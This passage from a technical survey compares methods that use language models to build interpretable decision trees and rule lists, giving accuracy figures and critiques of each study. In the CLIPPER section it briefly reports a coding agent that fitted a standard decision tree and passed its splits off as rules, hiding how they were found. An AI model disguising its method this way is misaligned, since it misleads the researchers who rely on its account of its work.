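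The lead on pictures is much larger, but so is the uncertainty. The scores are consistent with test sets of only about 15 to 25 pictures per task, so one picture would be worth four to seven points. PromptAgent scored 53% on one task, with a standard deviation of 40 points. APE fell by 17 points between the two versions despite using a newer model, and went from the best single-prompt method to the second worst. A 20-point lead across seven tasks is still unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is unreliable.

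Tree prompting did worse than three of the four single-prompt methods on text. It has to choose from prompts written in advance, so if none of them contains the right rule, no arrangement of them will help. On DT-Hard it scored 57.8%, while LSPs scored 96.8%.

For pictures, Wang and colleagues also compared LSPs with ProtoTree, a neural method from 2021 in which each node stores a small patch of a training picture and tests whether something similar appears in the new picture. ProtoTree averaged 84.3%, an ordinary decision tree on raw pixels got 68.2%, and an LSP whose rules GPT-4V wrote and Gemini applied reached 95.7%. People also labelled pictures better by following LSPs than by following ProtoTrees. Many of ProtoTree's patches miss the important part of the creature, and some of its branches depend on the background.

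The lead over ProtoTree initially depended on a strong learner model. In the preprint's main set-up, Gemini 1.0 both wrote and applied the rules and averaged 84.8%, about the same as ProtoTree. Using GPT-4V as the learner, with Gemini 1.0 still answering, added 11 points. With Gemini 1.5 Flash in both roles, the average was 96.8%, so a separate learner was no longer necessary.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 redraw training pictures with the creatures' key features intact. The LSPs from GPT-4V kept 90% to 100% of their accuracy on the redrawn pictures, more than ProtoTree did. This is a fairly easy test, because the redrawn pictures still show the features the rules use.

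### What the comparison isolates

All methods had the same limit on candidates, and the search took a similar time, at 233 seconds for an LSP and between 221 and 271 seconds for the single-prompt methods. Longer searches therefore don't explain the LSPs' better results. But LSPs differ from the single-prompt methods both in having branches and in telling their learner model to extract a predictive rule from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues note that most prompt optimisers aim instead to find a good description of the task.

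DT-Easy, the simplest symbolic task, shows that the second difference matters. APE and APO solved it perfectly with one prompt, so it doesn't need a tree. OPRO scored 50%, which is chance for two labels, so it evidently never found the rule, and adding branches alone would not have supplied it.

An LSP restricted to a single module would separate the two effects, but neither version reports its test accuracy. The closest substitute is an experiment that varies how the next leaf is chosen, which changes only where new rules go and keeps the rule-writing step and the branches. The preprint reports these results, in per cent.

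| Choice of leaf | DT-Hard | Waxwing | Waterthrush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.5 | 62.2 | 61.7 |
| By accuracy | 80.3 | 66.1 | 54.4 |
| By number of errors | 89.8 | 65.8 | 62.5 |

On DT-Hard, a tree that adds rules in random places does worse than APO's single prompt, which scored 77.8%, so the benefit depends on adding rules where the errors are. On the bird tasks, using error counts to decide where to add rules was at most four points better than choosing at random. The conference version raises the bottom-left figure in the table to 96.8 but leaves the other two in that column unchanged, so the three may come from different runs. The preprint's 19-point gap is safer to quote.

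The gap between the LSP and APE's single prompt on DT-Hard also differs between versions. In the preprint, APE's prompt scored 87.0%, less than three points behind the LSP. In the conference version, it scored 75.7%, 21 points behind.

Wang and colleagues suggest that branches help because each module has to find a rule for only part of the data, and because the answering model makes fewer mistakes with short instructions than with one prompt containing many conditions. Both explanations are plausible for GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. A strong model could probably infer the table for DT-Hard from the examples and apply it in one step, which would make the branches unnecessary.

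### Structure with newer models

Two later studies test structure more directly, and with newer models, although neither uses LSPs.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, also have a language model write rules and revise them using the examples with the largest errors. But they combine the rules by addition instead of branching. The model applies each rule to the text separately and returns +1 or −1 for the two labels, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. A logistic regression then combines these outputs with learned weights, as in Šuppa and Kopčan's work. Each rule set has at most ten rules.

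They then put the same rules into one prompt and let the model reach an overall verdict. This keeps the rules fixed and changes only how they are combined, which is what the LSP experiments lack. Averaged over six tasks, such as detecting fake reviews and signs of stress, the accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Regression | Rules in one prompt | Rules and weights in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
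| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.4 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 |

Applying the rules one at a time adds two to three points with all three models, while telling the model the weights makes results worse on average. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because Yang and colleagues selected the rules by how well they worked in it. The regression also needs a model call for every rule instead of one call in total.

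Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026), in *ContraPrompt*, found an effect of similar size for branches. Their method lets a model retry questions it got wrong. A second model compares the failed and successful reasoning and writes a rule about the difference. The rules go into a tree with at most two levels. Some rules always apply, while others apply only under a condition, such as "the question asks for a yes or no". Each question takes a single model call, with a prompt that contains the rules for its branch.

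With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the answering model, this approach beat the prompt optimiser GEPA on all four benchmarks, though by only 0.7 points on one. The largest gain, from 39.8 to 48.1, was on HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.5%, a difference of seven questions out of 98.

Rishav and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed. Giving the model all the rules at once, without branches, lowered scores by 6% on average relative to the full method. Removing the comparison of failed and successful attempts lowered them by 16%. Branches still help a model from late 2025, mainly when inputs vary, but the quality of the rules matters more.

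They also tested the method on a task with 139 labels for numbers in company filings, using DeepSeek-V3.1. It wrote 79 rules, 14 of them general and 65 spread over 11 branches for subjects such as debt, leases and tax. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 73.0% for GEPA and 67.2% for the original prompt. An LSP limited to four modules would probably need a long list in each module to hold so many distinctions.

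### Richer grammars

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their grammar is only a basic example and expect other tasks to need other operations. They also acknowledge that the search considers only accuracy, so programs can contain redundant rules, as the DT-Hard program does. They suggest cleaning up finished programs or penalising complexity during the search.

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) addresses both. Its programs decide whether a picture fits a concept, which the algorithm has to infer from a few positive and negative examples. In one task, all the positive pictures show candles and a birthday cake. A model asked to state the rule directly from the examples answered "contains candle or candles", which is also true of a negative picture.

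Their method works in three stages. A vision-language model first lists objects, properties and actions that appear in the examples. These words become part of a grammar that also contains functions for perception, such as listing the objects in a picture, and functions for logic: "and", "or", "not", counting and comparison. Every function has a type, so the search can't build a meaningless program that, say, compares a number with a picture. The last stage searches for up to ten seconds for the program that best fits the examples. For the birthday pictures, it should find a program like this:

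```
and(exists_object(get_objects(image), candles),
    exists_object(get_objects(image), birthday cake))
```

Here the language model only identifies what is in the picture, and ordinary code applies the rules. Since the program runs the perception functions once on the training pictures and stores the results, the search can try many candidates without further model calls.

If two programs are equally accurate, the one that the grammar makes more probable wins. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of all the steps that build it, so longer programs usually lose the tie. This acts as a mild penalty on complexity. The grammar also favours words that are typical of positive examples:

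P(word) ∝ (n₊ / N₊) × (n₊ / (n₊ + n₋))

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative pictures in which the word occurs, and N₊ is the total number of positive pictures. With six positive pictures, a word that occurs in all six and in two negative ones gets a weight of 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. A word that occurs in two positive pictures and no negative ones gets 2/6 × 1 = 0.33.

Across five datasets, the programs raised the average accuracy of five open models by 5.5 to 13.5 points over asking the model directly. The largest gains were on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of artificial scenes with complicated rules, where the models on their own did no better than chance. On COCOLogic, which uses real photographs, two of the five models did worse with programs.

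Wüst and colleagues also tested GPT-5. With extended reasoning and no program, it scored 78.5% on COCOLogic and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3. The version without extended reasoning scored 81.8% and 68.3% when a program used it for perception, and it used less than a sixth of the tokens (the word pieces that models process). These figures come from single runs, and CLEVR-Hans3 has only three concepts, so the gains of about three points are weak evidence, though the reduction in tokens is much clearer.

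A user can also change what a program can mention. On CLEVR-Hans3, some programs relied on the colours red and gold, which were common in the positive examples but unrelated to the true concept. Deleting the two words from the grammar raised accuracy by 13.3%. In an LSP, a user could rewrite a rule that mentions a colour, but the grammar would not stop the learner model from using that colour again in the next rule.

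The method's weak point is perception. One model often left object size out of its descriptions, even though it could recognise size when asked, and no search can find a rule about a property the descriptions omit. Adding a function that queries the model directly about size fixed this. Another model produced descriptions in the wrong format in about 13% of COCOLogic cases. The grammar also can't refer to a particular object, which makes it hard to express that one object is to the left of another.

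These programs allow richer logic than LSPs, but each one answers only a single yes/no question about a picture. *Imprompt* (2026) introduces a more general language for programs that people write themselves. It describes prompts and how they depend on each other separately from how a model runs them, so the same program can run as one long prompt or as a sequence of model calls in a fixed order. Its test cases include 114 functions that represent nine sections of statute law. The rules in a statute already exist, and someone only has to transcribe them. Learning a program of that size from labelled examples would be much harder, because each operation added to the grammar multiplies the number of programs to search.

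## Question trees refined by written feedback

Each node in the Agentic Classification Tree (ACT), which Grari and colleagues revised in 2026, contains one short yes/no question, whereas a module in an LSP can hold a long list of conditions. A language model writes the question, receives examples that the question sorted correctly and incorrectly, and then rewrites it, usually 10 or 20 times per node.

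### How ACT finds a question

ACT works on tasks with two labels, one positive and one negative. Training goes through these steps at each node.

1. Start with the question "Based on the provided example, does it belong to the positive class?"
2. Put the question to the language model for every training example at the node, and split the examples by the answer.
3. Calculate the weighted Gini impurity of the two groups.
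4. In each group, separate the examples whose answer matches their label ("yes" for positive, "no" for negative) from the others. Show a model up to 50 of each and ask for the one or two characteristics that best tell them apart.
5. Give a model the question, its impurity and the feedback on both groups, and ask what is wrong with the question.
6. Use TextGrad to turn this criticism into an editing instruction and then into a new question. Return to step 2.
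7. After the last round, keep the question with the lowest impurity, which may be an earlier one. Split the examples with it and start again at step 1 in each group.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues published the TextGrad framework in 2024. Its name refers to the gradient, which in neural-network training gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad uses written instructions for this purpose, such as an instruction to drop a symptom that both groups of patients share. Gini impurity is only a number, so it doesn't show which part of a question to change. The model gets that information from the comparison in step 4.

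The starting question names neither the task nor the classes, so the first split is close to random. Grari and colleagues chose this starting point so that the questions would come from the training data and not from the model's prior knowledge. This works only in part, because the model can infer from descriptions of patients that the task is medical and can use its medical knowledge when it rewrites the question.

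CART can try every column of a table, but there is no complete list of possible questions about a text, so ACT can only keep the best of the 10 or 20 questions it tries. Each round runs the new question on every example at the node. With 600 training texts, four levels and 20 rounds, this takes up to 4 × 20 × 600 = 48,000 short model calls, plus longer calls for feedback and rewriting.

### Three rounds at one node

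Grari and colleagues illustrate the process with written descriptions of patients who have either tuberculosis (the positive class) or allergic sinusitis. Each disease affects half of the patients, so the impurity is 0.50 before any split.

| Round | Question, slightly shortened | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does this belong to the positive class? | 0.495 |
| 1 | Are there severe systemic symptoms, such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever? | 0.470 |
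| 2 | Is there evidence of coughing up blood? | 0.468 |

According to the feedback after round 0, correct "yes" answers often involved coughing blood or weight loss, while wrong ones involved milder complaints such as itchy eyes. Some patients with a high fever or bloody cough had also received a "no". The model therefore wrote a round 1 question about severe symptoms. According to the next feedback, that question was too broad because fever and weight loss didn't separate the diseases well, and it should keep only the cough.

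An impurity of 0.468 is still close to 0.50. If the last question divided the patients into two equal groups, the majority in each would be only about 63%. The impurity would also be 0.468 if 6 of 100 patients coughed up blood and all 6 had tuberculosis. The other 94 would then include 44 with tuberculosis and 50 with an allergy, so stopping there would label 56 of the 100 patients correctly. In either case, the improvement from 0.470 to 0.468 amounts to about two patients in a training set of 600.

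A question about a single symptom can't separate the patients much better than this, since many people with tuberculosis don't cough up blood. The tree needs further questions for the patients who remain in mixed groups. With up to four questions per patient and 20 rounds at each node, ACT labelled between 68% and 82% of the test patients correctly, depending on the model.

### Restrictions on the questions

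Gini impurity doesn't depend on which group gets the answer "yes". Question A in the earlier film example has an impurity of 0.287, and a question with every answer reversed, such as whether the reviewer regrets watching the film, would have the same impurity. But in ACT's feedback, "yes" means the positive class, so 82 of the 100 reviews would count as errors under the reversed question, although the split is just as good.

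Grari and colleagues acknowledge that this link is artificial. They tried comparing the two branches directly, without calling any answer right or wrong, but found that the model made better use of feedback about errors. The drawback is that ACT rarely produces questions about the absence of something. ACT still keeps such a question if it has the lowest impurity, because the final choice uses only the impurity.

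The instructions for rewriting also allow at most two logical operators ("and" or "or") per question, which is enough to combine three symptoms, as in round 1. Without a limit, the model could lower the impurity by adding more and more conditions, and a single node could grow into the kind of long prompt that a tree is supposed to replace. Other instructions ban vague words such as "might" and require each new question to include a characteristic that the previous one lacked.

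These rules are requests to a language model, and no program enforces them. The round 2 question breaks the last rule because the previous question already mentioned coughing blood. The questions still stayed short, averaging 155 characters or fewer in every setting.

### Comparison with other prompting methods

Grari and colleagues tested ACT on five tasks. One was the tuberculosis task, and the others were recognising spam emails, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules), bank customers who will leave, and positive film reviews from IMDB. They turned each row of the bank data table into a short written profile. The jailbreak task had 923 training texts and 249 test texts, and each of the other tasks had 600 training texts and 600 test texts.

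They compared ACT with three ways of using a single prompt:

- **Chain-of-thought prompting** tells the model to reason step by step and uses no training examples.
- **DSPy**, a framework for optimising prompts, has the model reason about the training texts and keeps the cases where it reaches the right label. It then builds prompts with up to eight of these cases as solved examples and picks the prompt that scores best on the training set.
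- **TextGrad** by itself revises one prompt 36 times and keeps the version that does best on a separate validation set.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four small models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini. The last two columns show ACT with a fixed setting (depth three and ten rounds per node) and with the best setting for each task.

| Task | Chain of thought | DSPy | TextGrad | ACT, fixed | ACT, best |
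|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 62.3 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 84.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 93.4 |
| Bank customers | 49.8 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| IMDB | 94.1 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Average | 76.0 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

With the best settings, ACT leads DSPy by 4.7 points and TextGrad by 5.1. With the fixed setting, the leads shrink to 0.8 and 1.2 points, and ACT does worse than both on jailbreaks and IMDB.

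Grari and colleagues don't say how a user should choose the depth and number of rounds. For their headline figures, they use the setting with the highest test accuracy on each task, which normally makes a method look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because the best setting on every task was also the largest one they report, so always choosing the largest would have given the same results. It is unclear why the largest setting was depth four on three tasks but depth three on spam and IMDB.

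About four-fifths of ACT's lead over DSPy comes from the tuberculosis and bank tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting did no better than chance on the bank task, so the models' general knowledge was evidently of little use there. They had to learn from the labelled examples which of the bank's customers tend to leave. On IMDB, the models could already recognise a positive review, and ACT did no better than DSPy. Wang and colleagues designed IL-Bench around the same distinction between tasks a model can already do and tasks it must learn from examples.

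The comparison puts ACT at a disadvantage because the other methods began with a description of the task, while ACT had to work it out. But ACT also had more chances to revise its prompts. A full tree of depth four has 15 nodes, so 20 rounds at each node allow up to 300 revisions, compared with 36 for TextGrad. Some of ACT's gain could therefore come from the longer search rather than from the tree. More computation doesn't explain its lead over DSPy, though. On the tuberculosis task with GPT-4.1 Nano, ACT's largest setting used about 14.4 million tokens in training, and DSPy used 12.2 million. ACT's fixed setting used only 5.5 million and scored 1.5 points lower than DSPy.

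These results are for small models and single prompts. A larger model improved ACT more than it improved the other methods. Fine-tuned models were more accurate on most of the tasks.

### Depth, rounds and feedback

Grari and colleagues report results on three of the tasks for all four combinations of two depths and two numbers of rounds, again as average accuracies in per cent.

| Depth | Rounds per node | Tuberculosis | Jailbreaks | Bank customers |
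|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 69.0 | 89.8 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 69.5 | 91.0 | 63.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 72.8 | 93.4 | 65.2 |

Adding one level to the tree and adding ten rounds each help on all three tasks, by similar amounts. In a separate test on the tuberculosis task with GPT-4.1 Nano, the gains from more rounds flattened out after 10 to 20, and increasing the depth from five to six led to overfitting.

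More data allows deeper trees on some tasks. Grari and colleagues also trained ACT on the full set of 7,731 bank customers, of whom about a fifth left. With Gemma, accuracy was 75.0% at depth four and 82.7% at depth eight. Predicting that every customer stays would be right about 80% of the time, so the deeper tree is only slightly better than that baseline and the shallower one is worse. On the full tuberculosis set of 1,994 patients, three times as many as in the main experiment, the deeper tree still overfit. Going from depth five to depth eight raised Gemma's training accuracy from 74.8% to 81.4% but lowered its test accuracy from 72.8% to 71.9%.

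The number of examples in the feedback matters less. At depth four with 20 rounds, GPT-4.1 Nano scored 65.8% on the tuberculosis task when the feedback used at most five correct and five wrong examples per group, 70.0% with a limit of 20 of each, and 70.3% with a limit of 50. With 600 test patients, the difference between the last two scores is far too small to be meaningful.

### Testing many questions once

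Another approach is to write many questions and keep the best, rather than revise one. *GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) does this to predict which company founders will succeed. Its data covers 9,892 founders, of whom 9.9% count as successful because their company was sold, went public or raised money on a scale of more than $500 million.

GPTree starts with a description of the task. A language model reads the profiles of successful founders in batches of 250 and summarises what they have in common, and a second step merges the summaries. The model then proposes up to three questions for each field in the profile, such as education or earlier jobs. The program tests every question on the profiles of the founders at the node and keeps the one whose split has the lowest weighted Gini impurity. This removes questions about traits that are just as common among unsuccessful founders.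 Unlike ACT, GPTree gives the model no feedback on why a question failed.

With so few successes, almost every leaf has a majority of unsuccessful founders, so a tree that used majority vote would hardly ever predict success. Xiong and colleagues instead predict success when the share of successful founders in a leaf passes a threshold, usually around 0.3, which they chose with a validation set.

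In cross-validation with ten trees, an average of 37.3% of the founders a tree picked were successful (its precision), and it found an average of 27.1% of all successful founders (its recall). GPT-4o with a single prompt had a precision of 15.7% and a recall of 14.5%. The tree is clearly better, but it learned from about 6,000 labelled founders, while the prompt contained none.

Xiong and colleagues then let experts edit the finished trees. An expert could remove a node, collapse a branch, or have the model rebuild a branch using written advice, such as to consider whether the founder had worked at a large technology company. Editing the ten trees took two days. Precision rose to 40.8% and recall fell to 23.4%. F0.5, which combines the two and gives more weight to precision, fell from 33.4 to 33.2. On the validation data the experts worked with, it had risen from 35.4 to 37.3. The edits seem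 to have fitted the validation founders and carried over poorly to new ones.

The paper's main claim is that GPTree beats the best investors, with a precision of 7.8% against 5.6%. The 7.8% is the precision of the edited trees, scaled down to match a population in which 1.9% of founders succeed. The comparison is unfair to the investors, because they had to decide years before the outcome, whereas GPT-4o-mini, which wrote and answered the questions, was trained on text written after many of these companies had become famous.

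Three of the same researchers also worked on *GPT-HTree* (Pei, Alican and colleagues, 2025), which sorts founders into clusters by numerical similarity and fits an ordinary decision tree within each cluster. Despite its similar name, it isn't a tree of prompts. GPT-4 only writes the descriptions of the clusters, such as "Elite entrepreneurial leaders with VC-backed success", so a wrong description would mislead a reader without changing any prediction.

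The evidence for GPT-HTree is also weak. In its most successful subgroup, 17 of 18 founders succeeded. Adding artificial founders to balance the data lowered this group's success rate from 94% to 50%, or 17 of 34. Pei and colleagues report a rise from 19.75% to 50%, but only the first of those figures is scaled to the real-world success rate.

### Growing a tree without labelled examples

ACT and GPTree need labels to calculate impurity. *LogiPart* (Tavares, 2025) grows a tree from unlabelled texts to help explore a large collection. A language model reads at most 14 texts and writes a statement that should be true of half of them, for instance that the text focuses on public welfare. A much smaller model then takes a tenth of the collection and judges whether the statement is true of each text. The program gives each remaining text the same answer as similar texts that the model has judged.

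Without labels, the program can check only whether the split is reasonably even. It accepts a statement that is true of between 10% and 90% of the texts, and otherwise requests another, up to ten times. The language model reads the same small number of texts however large the collection is, so this takes far less computation than running it on every text.

Tavares then labelled each leaf with the most common topic among its texts and used the tree as a classifier. On news articles with four topics, the best version was 64% accurate on new texts, compared with 87% for a method that copies the topic of the most similar known texts. On bills from the US Congress it scored 4%, while two methods designed to find topics scored 57% and 59%. Tavares argues that the tree finds other distinctions, such as the purpose of a bill, which cut across the topics. Even if that is true, the method is a tool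 for exploration, as Tavares acknowledges, and a poor substitute for a classifier trained on the labels.

A language model can also build a tree from the definitions of the labels. In *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2025) used 32 labels for what an utterance does in a conversation, such as greeting someone or asking for clarification. They gave GPT-4 a table with each label's name, definition and an example. GPT-4 wrote a question that divided the labels into groups, then did the same within each group until every label had its own leaf.

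They compared yes/no questions with open-ended ones, whose answers describe each group of utterances. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions. The table shows weighted F1, which combines precision and recall and gives common labels more weight. A perfect score is 1.

| Type of question | 3 broad labels | All 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Open-ended, two answers | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Open-ended, two or more answers | 0.70 | 0.27 |

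Yes/no questions did worst on both sets of labels, which is a reason for caution about extending ACT to many labels. However, each test set had fewer than 200 utterances, and the answering model was weak.

The trees also show what can go wrong when nobody tests a question on labelled examples. In one tree, GPT-4 put greetings in the branch for utterances that request information. Whenever the answering model correctly judged that a greeting does not request information, it would send the greeting down the wrong branch. An impurity score on even a few dozen labelled utterances would probably have exposed this error.

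The best trees took into account how common each label was. Petukhova and Kochmar told GPT-4 to split off a label by itself if it was much more frequent than the rest. On all 32 labels, this raised the weighted F1 to 0.37 when GPT-3.5 answered the questions and to 0.67 when GPT-4o did. When they generated the tree three times, GPT-4o scored 0.67, 0.62 and 0.68, so the method is fairly stable.

Petukhova and Kochmar conclude that their trees can beat one that researchers had designed by hand, but they used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions in the hand-made tree and GPT-4o for the best generated tree. With GPT-3.5 in both, the hand-made tree had an F1 of 0.43 against 0.19, counting all labels equally. They didn't report testing the hand-made tree with GPT-4o, so the improvement may come entirely from the stronger model.

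Experts still design some trees themselves. In *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the questions come from BOSCC, an existing procedure for scoring recordings of children's behaviour. One of its trees has six yes/no questions and seven end points. The model answers each question without access to its earlier answers, and a program then follows the branches to a score.

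A tree of this kind reaches the right end point only if every answer on the path is correct. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all the answers on a four-question path right only 66% of the time. ACT learns its leaf labels from data, which gives it the same protection against consistent errors as tree prompting. The designers of a clinical scale can't relabel its end points to compensate for a model's mistakes, because each score has a fixed meaning.

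## Using the model to write the tree instead of answering inside it

Most of the trees described so far call a language model at every node on a text's path. Each call costs money and can return a wrong answer. A designer can make fewer calls in two ways. The model can read each text once and fill in a fixed list of features, which an ordinary decision tree then uses. Or the model can write the tests as program code during training, so the finished tree runs without a language model.

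### Filling in a table first

In concept tagging, a language model marks which concepts from a fixed list, such as particular symptoms, apply to a text, and CART then fits a tree to the marks. In Grari and colleagues' comparison, this approach scored 64.7% on the tuberculosis task and 58.1% on IMDB, while ACT with its best settings averaged 72.8% and 95.1%. The IMDB result is not far above guessing, probably because the tags left out information the task needed. For example, a tag can record that a review discusses the acting without recording whether the reviewer liked it.

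A better list of features might help. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the answers to yes/no questions as an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text. Each number is a 1 or a 0 for a question such as whether the sentence describes a physical action, so a reader can interpret it, unlike the individual numbers in an ordinary embedding.

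The paper tests the method by predicting brain activity in three people who listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, smaller models answered them for every ten-word stretch of the stories, and a linear regression turned the answers into predictions. For one listener, predictions based on just 29 of the questions had a correlation of 0.122 with the real activity, compared with 0.118 for an older interpretable method that used 985 features. The paper reports an average gain of 26% over that method, but the averages in one of its tables, 0.114 and 0.097, imply about 18%.

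Asking 674 questions takes 674 language-model calls per text, so Benara and colleagues trained a small neural network to produce all the answers in one pass. Its answers matched the original ones 88.5% of the time and predicted brain activity almost as well. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) trains a separate answering model for the same reason.

A decision tree uses only the answers along one path, so a fixed list of questions makes sense mainly when one call or one small network can answer them all together.

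Long lists of questions are also tiring to read. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) arrange the questions in levels from general to specific, so a reader can look at a general question instead of the specific ones aligned with it. When only a few questions were available, general ones tended to work better than the same number of specific ones.

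### CLIPPER: asking for one rule at a time

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, use the language model only during training. Their method, CLIPPER, adapts SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999 that searches for rules by trying combinations of conditions and measuring how well they fit. CLIPPER keeps SLIPPER's outer loop but asks a coding model for the rules. For a task with two labels, it works roughly as follows.

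1. Start with a default that predicts the more common label, here called negative, and give each of the n training examples a weight.
2. Draw up to 100 examples, favouring those with high weights, and show them to the model with their labels. Ask for one rule, written as a short Python function, that picks out a group of positive examples.
3. Run the rule on the whole training set. Let p be the total weight of the positive examples it matches and q the total weight of the negative ones.
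4. Keep the rule if √p − √q is higher than the score for giving every example the same label. Otherwise, discard the rule and adjust the default.
5. Give a rule that is kept the voting weight α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), where ε = 1/(2n) prevents division by zero.
6. Lower the weights of the positive examples that the rule matches, raise the weights of the negative ones that it matches, and go back to step 2.

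To classify a new example, the program adds the voting weights of all matching rules to the default and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The weighted rules form a short list rather than a tree, although each rule is a chain of conditions, much like a path through a tree. The median list had 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the settings.

In one round on Adult, a dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, the model could use a tool that returns p and q for any condition. It first tried married people with at least a bachelor's degree who work 40 hours a week or more, which gave p = 0.141 and q = 0.021. Adding a minimum age of 30 lowered q to 0.016 without changing p, so the model submitted that version. With 250 training examples, ε is 0.002 and α is about 1.04. Before rescaling, matched positive examples keep about 35% of their weight, and the weight of matched negative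 examples is multiplied by 2.8. This makes the next sample more likely to include people the rule wrongly matched.

### How well the rules work

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on five text tasks: detecting spam in text messages and YouTube comments, and classifying sentiment in sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0% when CLIPPER, like SLIPPER, could test only for the presence of words. CLIPPER did better still with regular expressions, patterns for strings of characters such as four digits followed by a slash. The table gives the percentage error for CLIPPER with regular expressions, SLIPPER, and HS-Tree, a decision tree fitted to word counts.

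| Task | CLIPPER, full text | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| YouTube spam | 8.3 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | 19.2 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| IMDb | 24.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Yelp | 19.6 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Average | 14.8 | 26.0 | 21.3 |

SLIPPER did unusually badly on YouTube spam, where its error was higher with 750 examples than with 50. Without that task, CLIPPER's lead in the table shrinks from 11 points to just under 8, which is still large.

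Kumar and colleagues attribute the lead to the model's knowledge of language. A statistical search needs several positive reviews containing "superb" before it can use the word, while a language model has already learned that it is praise. But these public datasets may also have been in the model's training data. On a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after that data ended, CLIPPER with the full text had an error of 6.9%, against 8.4% for SLIPPER. With word tests only, CLIPPER's error rose to 9.0%, so its advantage there came from being able to write richer patterns.

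The model's knowledge matters less on tables. Replacing the names of columns, labels and categories with meaningless codes raised the average error over eight datasets from 22.7% to 23.8%, though the change ranged from a 3.3-point rise to a 2.2-point fall across datasets. SLIPPER also catches up on tables with more data. With 2,000 examples, its error was 21.3%, slightly lower than that of any version of CLIPPER.

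Average error on seven tables with 1,200 examples was 22.4% with the loop, compared with 24.8% when the model wrote the complete classifier in one request. Part of the difference may come from the data, since a single request contains at most 100 examples while the loop draws a new sample every round. Boosting isn't essential, because a simpler loop that removes the examples each rule covers, then prompts the model for a rule about the rest, had an error of 22.5%.

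General-purpose coding agents can do the same job, but not always in the intended way. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using the model Sol installed a standard machine-learning library. In one of those runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied out the splits as if-then rules. When Kumar and colleagues repeated all the runs and forbade this, Sol's average error on the seven tables rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The finished rules were readable either way, but a reader could not tell from the rules how the agent had found them.

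### New code at each split

Other methods keep the tree and have the model write code for its nodes. Aug-Tree, from *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022), changes CART only slightly. CART first finds the phrase that gives the best split, such as "not good". GPT-3 then suggests 100 similar phrases, and the program drops any that would raise the impurity. The node tests whether a text contains any of the remaining phrases, which might include "bad", "poor" and "dull".

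A phrase that never occurs in the training texts doesn't change the impurity, so it can stay on the list and match later texts. Aug-Tree was more accurate than ordinary trees on the text datasets in the paper. But a node that tests for "dull" also matches "never dull", as it would with word counts.

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) gives the model more freedom by letting it write functions that calculate a number from the input. The algorithm picks the leaf that accounts for the most training error, much as LSPs do. It shows the model the path to that leaf and, for tasks other than images, some labelled examples from it. After the model writes its functions, the algorithm splits the leaf with the best combination of function and threshold. It can also reuse functions written for nodes higher up the path. The method resembles ACT, but uses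 code in place of the question.

The method's best version had an F1 of 98.8 at telling human writing from machine writing on a public dataset, just behind the 99.0 of Ghostbuster, a detector designed for the task. One of the most useful functions measured the share of quotation marks that are curly. The human texts mostly used only curly or only straight ones, while the machine texts often mixed them. Code can count this exactly, and few people would have thought to ask a language model about it. But the difference may be a quirk of how these texts were collected, in which case it would not help with others.

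These results come from a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, rather than from the single tree that the algorithm grows. The forest has 500 trees of up to 50 levels each, with up to 1,000 candidate functions. In the paper's chess experiments, the functions of a single model totaled up to 50,000 lines. A person can read any one function but could not work through the whole classifier.

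### Starting from what the model already knows

Even a good algorithm can learn little from a handful of labelled examples. The model's general knowledge can make up for some of the missing data if the table's columns have meaningful names. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge in three steps.

1. The model receives a description of the task and the names and types of the columns, but no data. It writes simple rules such as "age ≥ 20" and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10.
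2. A program builds a tree of three or four levels from these rules. At each node it starts with the rules that have the highest confidence and picks the one with the lowest Gini impurity on the labelled examples.
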